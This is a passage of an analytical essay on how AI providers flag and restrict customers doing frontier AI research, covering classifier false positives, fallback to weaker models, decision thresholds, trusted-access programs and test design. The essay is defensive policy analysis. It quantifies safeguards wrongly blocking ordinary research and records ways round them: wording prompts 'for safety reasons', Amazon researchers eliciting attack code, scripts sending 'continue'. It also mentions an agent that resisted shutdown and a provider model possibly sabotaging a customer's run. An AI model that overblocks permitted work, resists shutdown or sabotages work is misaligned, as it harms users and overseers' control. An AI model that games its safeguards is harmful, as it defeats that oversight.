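Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this kind of suspicion did more damage than the flags. If the safeguard touched 0.03% of queries but people worried about 3%, which is his guess, a hundred queries came under suspicion for each one that Anthropic altered. He would have preferred a visible switch to a weaker model, even in ten times as many cases. He also thinks some critics overreacted, since every AI company trains its models to hold back in ways that users cannot see. But an intervention that comes and goes is much harder for customers to learn than a model's fixed habits, which they can pick up by using it for a while.

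### Errors under visible fallback

Making the fallback visible removed most of this doubt. Nathan Lambert writes in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that he can now try Fable 5 on his work and see whether Anthropic restricts him. He had expected the company to restrict AI research eventually.

The visible version makes mistakes. A commenter on Lambert's post triggered a flag by asking why so little research had followed a 2012 paper on hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to break a task into smaller ones. The commenter doesn't name the flag's category, but it was most likely frontier development, and flagging a question about the history of a method from 2012 is a clear error by any definition. Another user asked Fable 5 to check and repair the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint and got Opus 4.8 instead. That user thought the weaker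 model's work was good and would not have noticed the switch without the notice.

Agents' Last Exam, an outside test made up of long tasks for AI agents with checkable results, gives a rough idea of how much a switch lowers the success rate. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% where the safeguards had diverted work to Opus 4.8. If the two groups of tasks were equally hard, which nobody has shown, switching led to about one fewer success in every 19 tasks. Other classifiers triggered most of those switches, but the fallback model was the same.

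Some harms don't show up in a count of flags. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher named Nick, who studies the inner workings of models and says Fable 5 cooperates as long as he writes "for safety reasons" every few words and never writes "improve". Mowshowitz assumes this is mostly a joke. If people did write this way, honest customers would waste time on their wording, and the provider would learn less from what customers say about their purposes. Another commenter on Lambert's post, who builds language models for genomes, won't even try Fable 5 and so never adds to the count of false positives.

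Research that combines AI with another science may be especially exposed to wrong flags. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, mocked the safeguard in a post that Goldman quotes, imagining a model that becomes "a bit dumb" about the AI part of Alzheimer's research. He was describing what the policy implied and did not report being flagged himself.

A customer who reports a mistake may help Anthropic to correct the classifier, but doesn't get the lost afternoon back.

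### What other safeguards' error rates can tell us

Many of the best-known complaints about Fable 5 concern biology and cybersecurity. A reporter at Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and got the weaker model, though the question worked normally the next day. *The Day After Mythos* reports that a cybersecurity researcher could trigger a switch by typing "Hi!", because Claude's stored memories mentioned security work. The frontier development classifier did not make these errors, but it could make one like the second, since Anthropic's classifiers read stored memories and an engineer's memories may be full of references to training clusters.

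The better-documented safeguards provide some limits. Constitutional classifiers are Anthropic's filters trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The 0.05% of real traffic that the newer weapons filter flagged is not a false positive rate, but it sets a ceiling on one. Even if every flag was a mistake,

false positive rate ≤ flagged share ÷ (1 − base rate).

When misuse is rare, the right-hand side nearly equals the share of requests flagged, so the newer filter wrongly flagged at most about 0.05% of legitimate requests. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% for the hidden safeguard on frontier development implies a false-positive rate of at most about 0.03% across all legitimate traffic. The rate could be far higher among machine-learning engineers, and also under the broader visible version of the safeguard.

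Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier in August. It had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

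So about 15 of every 100 earlier fallbacks remained. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. If it caught all of them, at least 85 of the original 100 fallbacks were unnecessary, and the launch version's precision was at most about 15%, if blocking dual-use research counts as correct. The true figure could be lower, because the new classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless as a safety margin. Anthropic did not publish the total number of biology requests, so readers cannot calculate a false positive rate.

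A similar rewrite might make the frontier development classifier wrongly flag coursework, old papers and small models less often. These correspond roughly to the questions about symptoms and lab results that the biology revision let through. The rewrite would do less for a safety team that needs a real pretraining pipeline. That team is like the professional biologists, whose dual-use requests Fable 5 kept blocking after the biology revision.

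Independent testers measured how often the safeguards interrupted their benchmarks. The Batch collected the results for Fable 5, and Latent Space reported one result for Fable 5.1.

| Test | Share affected | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5 | About 8% | Tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 | 9% | Questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 | About 35% | Long agent tasks |
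| Vals AI, Fable 5 | Nearly 100% | Biology and cybersecurity questions |
| Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.1 | About 4% | Output tokens |

One of the Artificial Analysis figures is a share of tasks and the other is a share of text, so the fall from 8% to 4% does not show that the classifiers became twice as accurate. None of the rows isolates frontier development. For example, most of the fallbacks at Artificial Analysis were on science questions.

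The tests show how badly an average can mislead. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. On more than a third of those questions, therefore, Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Most exam questions of this kind are presumably harmless.

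Even visible fallback made tedious work for testers. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so testers who wanted only Fable 5's results had to search the logs and remove the tasks Opus 4.8 had answered. They could not have done this if the fallback had been hidden.

### Concentration of research and the move to open models

Critics also worry about the effect on AI research if a few companies keep the best tools for themselves. Anthropic's researchers can use Mythos 5 without the restriction on frontier development, but outsiders cannot. If the stronger model speeds up research, Anthropic's lead grows, and it can use that lead to build the next model.

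Lambert thinks science can't advance inside a single organization, because a result becomes knowledge only after independent people have tested it and built on it. He wants the provider to give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards after checking who they are. The cofounders of the AI company Nous Research, quoted in *AI Waves 13*, objected to the reassurance that the hidden safeguard would affect fewer than 0.1% of organizations. They said these might be the "critical outlier people that move mountains". If they are right, the harm to research could be much larger than that figure suggests, but those people would also be the most able to build something dangerous.

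adlrocha passes on a comparison by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI and chips, with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Five countries that already had nuclear weapons agreed that nobody else should build them, and India refused to sign. The comparison captures the unfairness well. It is weaker as an argument against the restriction, because a treaty can be unfair and still reduce the number of countries with nuclear weapons. A better objection is that the treaty's nuclear powers at least promised to work toward disarmament, and that governments negotiated its terms in public. Anthropic decided its terms alone.

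adlrocha also turns a principle of Anthropic's chief executive against the company. Amodei has written that people facing government action should have AI at least as capable as the government's. adlrocha sees no reason why this should apply to governments and not to AI companies. There is one, since a government can imprison people and Anthropic can only refuse to serve them. That difference would shrink if a company's AI became powerful enough to dominate an economy, which is the future many of these critics have in mind.

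The restriction may also have damaged the case for AI safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it strengthened the argument that safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". According to Mowshowitz, Ball later credited Anthropic with correcting its mistake quickly and considered the remaining safeguards crude but basically necessary. Some people who saw only his first reaction have probably kept that suspicion.

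Wrong flags may also lead developers to switch to open models, which they can use without anyone's permission. adlrocha argues that restrictions speed up this move, and cites US controls on chip exports, which he thinks pushed Chinese companies to develop their own open models. He is unsure whether open models can catch up with Fable, and doesn't say how many developers have switched. If many did, the provider would have less activity to monitor. When a careful team leaves after three wrong flags, the provider only loses a customer. But if a reckless startup leaves for the same reason, its next self-improvement loop becomes a missed case, because no provider will see it.

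### What a missed case costs

Anthropic defends broad safeguards, especially in biology, by arguing that some mistakes are much worse than others. An engineer mistakenly given Opus 4.8 can appeal, rephrase the request or use another company's model. If a customer's loop produced a dangerous AI and someone released its weights, nobody could recall every copy.

Mowshowitz adds that critics should compare Fable 5, which falls back to Opus 5% of the time, with using Opus all the time, because Anthropic was never going to give the public Mythos 5 without safeguards. This is a fair reply to people who object to any fallback. It is weaker for researchers whose whole job falls within the restricted category, because the new model is effectively unavailable to them.

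Missing one request is also much less serious than missing a loop. A long project gives a classifier many chances. If it catches only 10% of revealing requests and a project sends 50 of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%,

provided that the errors are independent. They usually aren't, but the provider still doesn't need to stop every request to notice a project.

A missed case can disrupt a provider's business even when it does little harm. In June, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code demonstrating an attack. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone for almost three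 weeks. Yet every older and weaker model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so programmers around the world were interrupted more often to make Fable 5 withhold something other models would provide. The interruptions may have been worth accepting to get the model back, but they show that errors affect a provider differently from society as a whole. Customers bear most of the harm from a wrong flag, while a missed case can bring government intervention for the provider. But the provider would not bear all the harm from a catastrophe either, so its own interests could make it too strict or too lenient.

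### When acting is worth it

A simple rule from decision theory combines these costs. Let P be the probability that a customer is hazardous, L the loss that the provider would avert by acting against a hazardous customer, and C the cost of acting against a legitimate one. Acting is better than doing nothing when

P × L > (1 − P) × C.

The left side is the expected benefit and the right side the expected cost. Adding P × C to both sides gives P × (L + C) > C, so the provider should act when

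P > C ÷ (C + L).

If L equals C, the threshold is 50%. If L is a thousand times C, it is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%.

A test can therefore be worth acting on even if nearly all its flags are wrong. In the earlier example, a test flagged 9 hazardous organizations and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so a flagged organization had a 0.9% chance of being hazardous. If L is 1,000 times C, acting on every flag would prevent losses of 9,000 C and cause losses of about 1,000 C.

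Nearly everything then depends on L, which is the harm a disaster would do, multiplied by the chance that a hazardous loop would cause it and by the share of that chance that the provider's action would remove. That share can be small. In the Amazon case it was close to zero, because an attacker could have asked a different model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reviewers, Ana and Ben, agree that a disaster would cost $1 trillion. Ana thinks a hazardous loop has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, and Ben thinks one in a billion. They also agree on the effects of two responses. Asking a customer who, if anyone, reviews its agent's changes would remove 10% of the risk, because some customers would start reviewing them, and would cost a legitimate customer $100 in staff time. A ban would remove only half the risk, because some banned customers would carry on elsewhere, and would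 cost a legitimate customer $100,000.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from a hazardous loop | $1 million | $1,000 |
| L for a question | $100,000 | $100 |
| Threshold for a question | 0.1% | 50% |
| L for a ban | $500,000 | $500 |
| Threshold for a ban | 17% | 99.5% |

The startup with the self-rewriting agent had about a 3.5% chance of being hazardous after a reviewer allowed for overlapping signs. Ana would question it but not ban it, and Ben would do neither. They could disagree about what to do even if they agreed on every fact in the startup's account. A better classifier wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it would improve their estimate of P but not change L.

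No available data can settle whether one in a million or one in a billion is closer. Researchers disagree about how far a loop can go on a customer's hardware, and there is no record of past disasters to count. If the concern is that a customer will speed up AI development, people disagree about whether L is even positive. If faster progress made the world safer, no value of P would justify the restriction on those grounds.

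L also changes with the model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, and that model's cybersecurity safeguard triggers less often than Fable 5's. This fits the rule, since a missed case does less harm when the model is less dangerous, which raises the threshold.

A ban needs a higher P than a question because its cost to a legitimate customer rises much faster than its benefit. In the example, a ban averts five times as much loss as a question but costs an innocent customer a thousand times as much. Ana's 17% threshold only shows when a ban is better than doing nothing. For a ban to be better than a question, the extra loss it averts has to justify the extra cost:

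P > $99,900 ÷ ($99,900 + $400,000) ≈ 20%.

The answer to a question can also change P. If the startup could not produce records of who had checked its agent's changes, P would rise to about 24% on the earlier figures, and Ana would then have grounds for a ban, though Ben still would not.

The rule gives strange results when L is enormous. If Ana thought the chance of disaster was one in a thousand, her threshold for a question would fall to 0.0001%. That is below the 0.01% base rate in the earlier example, so she would question all 100,000 organizations without testing them first. Her threshold for a ban would be 0.02%, so almost any sign of hazard would be enough to close an account. A provider that reaches this point should doubt its estimate of L before acting on it. It should also consider possible catastrophes when it estimates C, because critics can describe those too, such as one company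 gaining control of the most powerful technology in history, or a safety method arriving too late because its inventors couldn't get a working model.

The rule applies to one customer at a time, so it omits costs to customers whom the provider never flags. Suppose that secretly weakening a customer's answers has the same C and L as Ana's question. Acting on the 9 hazardous organizations averts $900,000 in losses, and acting on the 1,000 legitimate ones costs $100,000. If a tenth of the 100,000 organizations also spend $100 each double-checking answers that nobody has weakened, they lose another $1 million, and the policy does more harm than good. A visible safeguard that removed the need for this checking could flag eight times as many legitimate organizations, at a cost of $800,000, and still do more good than harm.

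## Choosing a response and checking that it works

A provider can do more than question a customer, ban it or give it a weaker model. The table below lists eight responses, roughly from least to most severe. The evidence column is a judgment, based on the decision rule, of how much evidence each response needs, with more severe responses needing stronger evidence.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Cost to a legitimate customer | How the customer can appeal |
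|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | One or two weak signs | Some privacy | It can't, because it doesn't know, so the provider should delete the note after a fixed time |
| Ask the customer | One moderate sign | An hour or two of staff time | Send better records or ask for another reviewer |
| Fall back to a weaker model | A request on a restricted subject | A somewhat worse answer | Report the flag |
| Refuse with a reason | A request that no available model should answer | The task stops | Ask a person to review that request |
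| Require verification | Signs that continue after an unclear answer | Paperwork, and days or weeks of waiting | Apply again with stronger evidence |
| Limit volume | A large project with no proof of supervision | Slower research | Show who reviews the work |
| Suspend the account | A substantial chance of hazard, and a second reviewer who agrees | All work with the provider's models stops | Get a quick review from someone who took no part in the decision |
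| Notify other providers or authorities | Strong evidence of serious harm or fraud | Refusals elsewhere, or an investigation | Have a correction sent to everyone who received the notice |

The order is only rough. Switching a customer to a weaker model can burden them more than asking them a short question, but software can do it within a second, whereas a question requires staff and may take several days. Providers also combine responses. For example, OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards can block, slow or reroute a request before the model finishes, and the model may also decline the request on its own.

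The best response depends on the harm. Falling back to a weaker model makes sense against a rival, because it withholds the best model's help. It does little about an unsupervised loop, because the weaker model can also run experiments all night without anyone reading the changes. A volume limit would hinder a customer distilling the model far more than a research loop, which may need only a few thousand requests. To slow a loop, the provider would have to limit how long an agent can work between messages from a person. The owner could get around that limit with a script that sends "continue" every hour, though the provider would then have evidence of deception.

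If the provider suspects sabotage by its own model, it should offer the customer a different model along with the warning.

Suspension is easiest to justify when the customer's purpose is dangerous. McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic blocked several accounts whose use could have supported bioweapons development. An unsupervised research agent is more ambiguous, so the provider should normally ask the customer about it first. Notifying others is the most serious response because the provider can't fully undo it. Another company may turn the customer away and never learn that the provider was wrong.

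Customers can also report some incidents themselves. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to report any suspected misuse of their access within 24 hours. A similar requirement for customers who run research agents would have covered the hypothetical trading firm whose agent resisted a shutdown for an afternoon, which the firm had no legal duty to report.

An appeal is useful only if it reaches someone who can change the decision. In an email to a customer with special access for security work, Anthropic (2026) offers a form for disputing a suspected false positive and says that its team will review the specific block. OpenAI's support staff, however, can't override the result when an individual fails its identity check, or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also admits that a technical error in its verification process led it to remove some individual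 accounts' access. It apologized, but the people affected have to apply again, with no guarantee of regaining access.

### Trusted access in cybersecurity and biology

Trusted access programs lift some restrictions for customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for them in biology. Current systems can't reliably determine whether an output is dangerous, so the paper proposes checking whether the user is trustworthy, much as banks check their customers under rules against money laundering. The argument also applies to AI research, where a safety team and a frontier laboratory may ask for the same code.

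Anthropic's most developed program is for cybersecurity. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most security work because the skills that help a defender find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access for people who need to do more of this work.

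| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Attacking systems with permission, to find their weaknesses | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

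An individual shows a passport or other photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work.

For Red Team Access, the organization must also prove that it does such work. A testing firm might cite a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report or client reference. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

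Approved customers face fewer cybersecurity blocks on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and can use the Mythos models, which Anthropic doesn't offer to the public. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and several other activities remain prohibited at every level. Customers may use the access only for their own organization unless Anthropic separately approves a service they provide to others. Anthropic normally keeps their data to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

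Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program does a similar job for biologists. Members can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more professional biology. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, reports that the company had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. Researchers can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

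OpenAI took a more open approach than Anthropic from the start. It began its pilot program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. When OpenAI added new tiers in April, Anthropic was giving only about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview, as Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

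The program is now part of OpenAI's Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue, for individuals and organizations, reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol. Daybreak Red, for organizations only, also reduces them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and includes a specialized model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that individuals must pass a government ID check and use a physical security key, so that a stolen password alone doesn't give access to the account.

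After approval, reduced refusals stay off until the customer turns them on. This is sensible because an engineer can keep the normal safeguards for everyday work and relax them only for tasks that need it.

OpenAI's biology program comes closest to collecting what a provider would want to know about a research loop. An organization's project must fit its mission, and the organization must name someone to oversee access and watch for misuse by its own staff. A program for AI research could similarly require organizations to name someone to review what their agents change.

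### Whether any program covers AI research

None of these programs lifts a restriction on AI research. Anthropic's cybersecurity program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, and its life-sciences program leaves all the safeguards outside biology in place. A biologist who trained a protein model on an unusual chip could therefore have full access to Mythos's biology capabilities and still trigger the safeguard on frontier LLM development.

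Anthropic may have a program that it doesn't advertise. Its *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* mentions "several verification programs" and directs customers to a portal to see which are available to them. OpenAI's advertised programs cover cybersecurity and biology, but it hasn't announced a comparable safeguard on AI research that a program would need to lift.

Nathan Lambert proposes exempting vetted academics and nonprofit researchers, which would fill this gap. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, he argues that Anthropic should have created such a program before it restricted these researchers. The only counterargument he accepts is that Anthropic wants to control frontier AI, and he thinks it could do this by checking who its customers are.

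Anthropic already makes some of the necessary checks for another purpose. *Expanding support for scientists* explains that the leader of an academic or nonprofit research group must complete a verification form to get Anthropic's subscription for scientists. The company would mainly need to add questions about computing power and supervision.

Lambert's proposal would work best against the risk of helping a careless rival, since few universities could train a leading model. But knowing who the customer is doesn't remove that risk. Lambert wants to keep open AI research viable and counts Olmo, an open language model, among its successes. Anyone can build on openly published methods, so an honest, reputable researcher may still speed up a developer who is dishonest or has poor safeguards. A university address is also weak evidence of supervision, because a professor may know very little about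 what a student's agent is doing.

The most serious objection to such a program is that the provider would be vetting people who compete with it. Lambert complains that Anthropic trusts only itself to mediate cutting-edge AI research. An applicant might have to describe an unpublished idea to a company that could use it, then let the same company store the conversations in which they develop it. The provider could also approve friendly universities quickly and leave a rival's application waiting. Ordinary delays are common enough that a deliberate one could go unnoticed. Anthropic says that its reviews for Red Team Access currently take longer than the two-week target because of high demand. A doctoral student planning three years of experiments also can't depend on access that a company may withdraw at its sole discretion.

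The provider could avoid some of this by asking about supervision and computing power instead of ideas. A laboratory can show that an expert reads every change without revealing what it hopes to discover. An independent reviewer could also examine the details and give the provider only the grades on the five criteria. Anthropic already reviews every application for its highest cybersecurity level with the US government. But a government has its own interests, and a foreign university might not trust the US government any more than it trusts Anthropic. At its release in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations.

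### A university group with eight processors

Suppose a university group leaves an agent running every night on eight processors. The agent runs a loop like Karpathy's on a small language model, and a student looks at the scores in the morning.

The provider sees two weak signs, the repeated cycles and the lack of human messages. If one customer in 10,000 is hazardous and each sign triples the odds, the chance that this group is hazardous is about 0.09%. Ana, the more worried of the two reviewers imagined earlier, would ask a question at 0.1%, which is just above that. The true figure is probably lower than 0.09%, because the two signs usually occur together and only eight processors appear in the logs. Ana would log the account and leave the group alone.

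The five criteria support that decision. The group gets the same grades as the student with the overnight agent in the earlier table, except on computing, where it gets a 1 instead of a 0. Under the rule, the loop isn't hazardous, because the improved model plays no part in the next round.

One night the agent asks how to divide the model among the eight processors, and the classifier wrongly flags the request. Unless the group has set up fallback, it may lose the night's work. When the group reports the flag, a reviewer should confirm the mistake, add the request to the classifier's training examples and make sure the flag doesn't count against the account. If this kept happening, the group would be a good candidate for the program Lambert wants.

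The provider should ask about supervision if the trained model starts to propose experiments, or if the logs start to show 400 processors instead of eight. If both happened while the student still read only the scores, the group would be running a hazardous loop under the rule. The provider could then give the group a few weeks to arrange for an expert to examine each round, and limit the group's volume if it didn't.

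### An unknown company with 4,000 processors

Suppose a company unknown to the provider opens an account. Within a week, its agents are restarting failed jobs, changing settings and reading logs from a training run on 4,000 processors, and no person sends a message for days.

If each processor carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, three months of training would use

4,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

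This is more than the training limit in Anthropic's proposed federal law, so the company gets at least a 2 for computing, and perhaps a 3. The reviewer doesn't know any of the other grades.

In the earlier worked example, logs of training on more than 100 processors multiplied the odds by 25. The lack of human messages adds little, perhaps a factor of 1.2, because most companies that train on this scale leave their agents alone. The odds become

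(1 ÷ 10,000) × 25 × 1.2 = 0.003,

or a probability of about 0.3%. Ana would ask the company about its work immediately, but she is a long way from the 20% she would need before preferring a ban to a question.

While Ana waits for a reply, the classifier will probably send some requests about distributed training to a weaker model. She should also check whether the provider's own model has made unrequested changes to the run, since the company could be a victim of sabotage.

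She asks what the company is building, whether any version of it helps run the next round, who reviews the agents' changes, and what safeguards the product will have. She also asks for the review records from three dates she chooses, which are harder to invent than a general statement about careful engineering.

| What Ana learns | Decision | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The company is training a weather model, and its engineers examine each round | Leave the account alone and treat any flags as mistakes | The system begins to carry out its own development |
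| It is training a model near the frontier, with expert review and good safeguards | Keep the fallback that applies to every customer, and take no further action over the loop | Review lapses, or the safeguards turn out to be poor |
| The same model has poor safeguards | Keep the fallback and treat the company as a careless rival | Good evidence of better safeguards |
| The system runs its own next round and nobody reads the changes | Limit volume until an expert examines each round, and suspend the account if the company refuses | Convincing records of review |
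| The company doesn't reply | Require verification and limit volume | A reply with records, or signs of fraud |

A customer's failure to supply records doesn't justify a suspension by itself. On the earlier figures, it multiplies the odds by 9, which brings the probability to only 2.6%. Some innocent companies lose emails or have slow lawyers.

Suppose the company then submits a registration number that belongs to a bakery. If a false identity multiplies the odds by 10, the probability rises to about 21%, just above Ana's threshold. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because a company that lies about its identity is also more likely to ignore questions. But Ana set her threshold for an average hazardous loop, and one with 4,000 processors could do more damage, which is a reason to act at a lower probability. She should have a second reviewer look at the evidence before she suspends the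 account. Ben, who thinks a disaster is a thousand times less likely, wouldn't have sent the company any questions.

The false registration would also justify warning other providers about that identity. Ana has no direct evidence that nobody supervises the training run, so that suspicion would not justify a warning.

### Building a test

Reviewers and classifiers can both seem to work well when nobody checks them against cases with known answers. A provider therefore needs a labelled set of projects that people have already sorted into hazardous and legitimate.

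The test set should include many legitimate projects that look suspicious, such as a university course on distributed training, a benchmark that measures skill at AI research, and a study of self-improvement whose author describes it in alarming terms. Easy examples are of little use, because a classifier that can distinguish a bakery's website from a chip design may still flag a safety team's pretraining pipeline. The labels should depend on facts from outside the traffic, including who reviewed the changes. If labelers have only the traffic to go on, they may make the same mistakes as the classifier, and the test can't detect those.

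Because there are no confirmed cases to draw on, staff would have to stage the hazardous examples, using models too weak to be dangerous. They would open ordinary accounts, run self-improvement loops without any visible supervision, and measure how long investigators took to notice.

Anthropic has tested its biology safeguards in a comparable way. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for ways around the company's biological weapons classifiers. In October, the company said it had met its goal of matching or exceeding the participants in its public reward program. A similar system could look for ways to hide a research loop, such as dividing it among several accounts.

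### The rule of three

Even if a classifier flags none of 30,000 legitimate cases, its false positive rate may be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false flags in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small values of p this gives

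p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If the provider finds no false flags in 30,000 cases, it can be 95% confident that the false-flag rate is below 0.01%. This follows from the rule of three, which sets the limit at 3 divided by the number of cases. A single false flag would raise the limit to about 0.016%.

In the earlier example with 100,000 organizations, just over half of the flags were wrong even at a rate of 0.01%.

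The cases have to be independent. If the provider takes 30,000 requests from 60 long agent sessions, and the classifier tends to give every request in a session the same label, the sample is closer to 60 independent cases. With 60 cases, the limit is 5%, which is 500 times as high as with 30,000.

To estimate how often it falsely flags customers overall, the provider needs a random sample of them. That sample may include only two or three safety teams, so the provider should separately test legitimate projects that are hard to tell from hazardous ones. If it tests 300 of these and falsely flags none, it can be 95% confident that its false-flag rate for such projects is below 1%.

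Staff can collect 30,000 legitimate cases without investigating each one. If hazardous use is as rare as one case in 10,000, a random sample of 30,000 contains about three hazardous cases. Staff can therefore investigate only the cases the classifier flags and assume that nearly all the rest are legitimate.

The same arithmetic applies to missed cases. If investigators find all 30 staged loops, they could still be missing up to about 10% of loops like those. Staging 300 would lower the limit to 1%, but it would cost far more, and real customers may hide their loops in ways the staff didn't think of.

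### Second reviews and appeals

In a blind second review, another person judges the same evidence without knowing the first decision. Where possible, the provider should also remove the customer's name, especially if the customer is a competitor.

Reviewers can appear to agree more than they do. Suppose that two people each clear 98% of accounts and flag the other 2% at random. They will agree about

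0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 96%

of the time, even though neither has learned anything about the customers. It is more informative to count only the accounts that at least one of them flagged. These two reviewers would agree on about 1% of those.

The share of appeals that customers win can mislead too. If a provider flags 1,000 customers, 50 appeal and 30 win, then 60% of the appeals succeeded, but the provider has confirmed mistakes in only 3% of its flags. The other 950 customers may have accepted a correct decision, or they may have been too busy to argue, so the provider should also review a random sample of their cases. A low share doesn't always mean there were few mistakes. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check, so appeals to them would never succeed, however often the check was wrong.

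### What to publish, and signs of failure

Along with the number of flags, a provider should publish the share that reviewers found to be correct, the results of tests with staged loops, the share of appeals that succeeded and the usual time before a customer got access back. Without these figures, the system is almost impossible to judge. For each figure, the provider should say whether it counted requests, sessions or organizations. It can report how often its classifier is wrong and still keep the details of how the classifier works private.

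Changes in the rules make false-positive figures harder to compare. Anthropic said in September that its new cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, partly because it now allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Customers benefit from fewer false positives whatever the cause, but allowing more kinds of work doesn't make the classifier better at recognizing the work Anthropic still restricts. Running the old and new classifiers on the same labelled set, under the same rules, would separate the effect of the rule change from any improvement in the classifier.

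A concentration of flags on academics is one sign that the classifier may be failing. If universities made up 5% of the customers doing AI research but received 40% of the flags, the classifier might be reacting to the subjects that academics study. The flags might also be correct, if academics did more of the restricted work. The provider can find out by comparing the share of flags that are wrong for universities and for companies. If 90% of the flags on universities were wrong, compared with 50% of those on companies, the provider should correct the classifier before acting on more of its flags.

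Other failures are easier to miss. The number of flags may fall because the classifier has improved, or because the safety researchers it kept interrupting have switched to an open model. A provider could check by contacting some of the customers who left soon after being flagged. It should also be concerned if its investigators spend a year questioning rivals about pretraining code but never ask a customer like the startup whether anyone reads the changes its agent makes.
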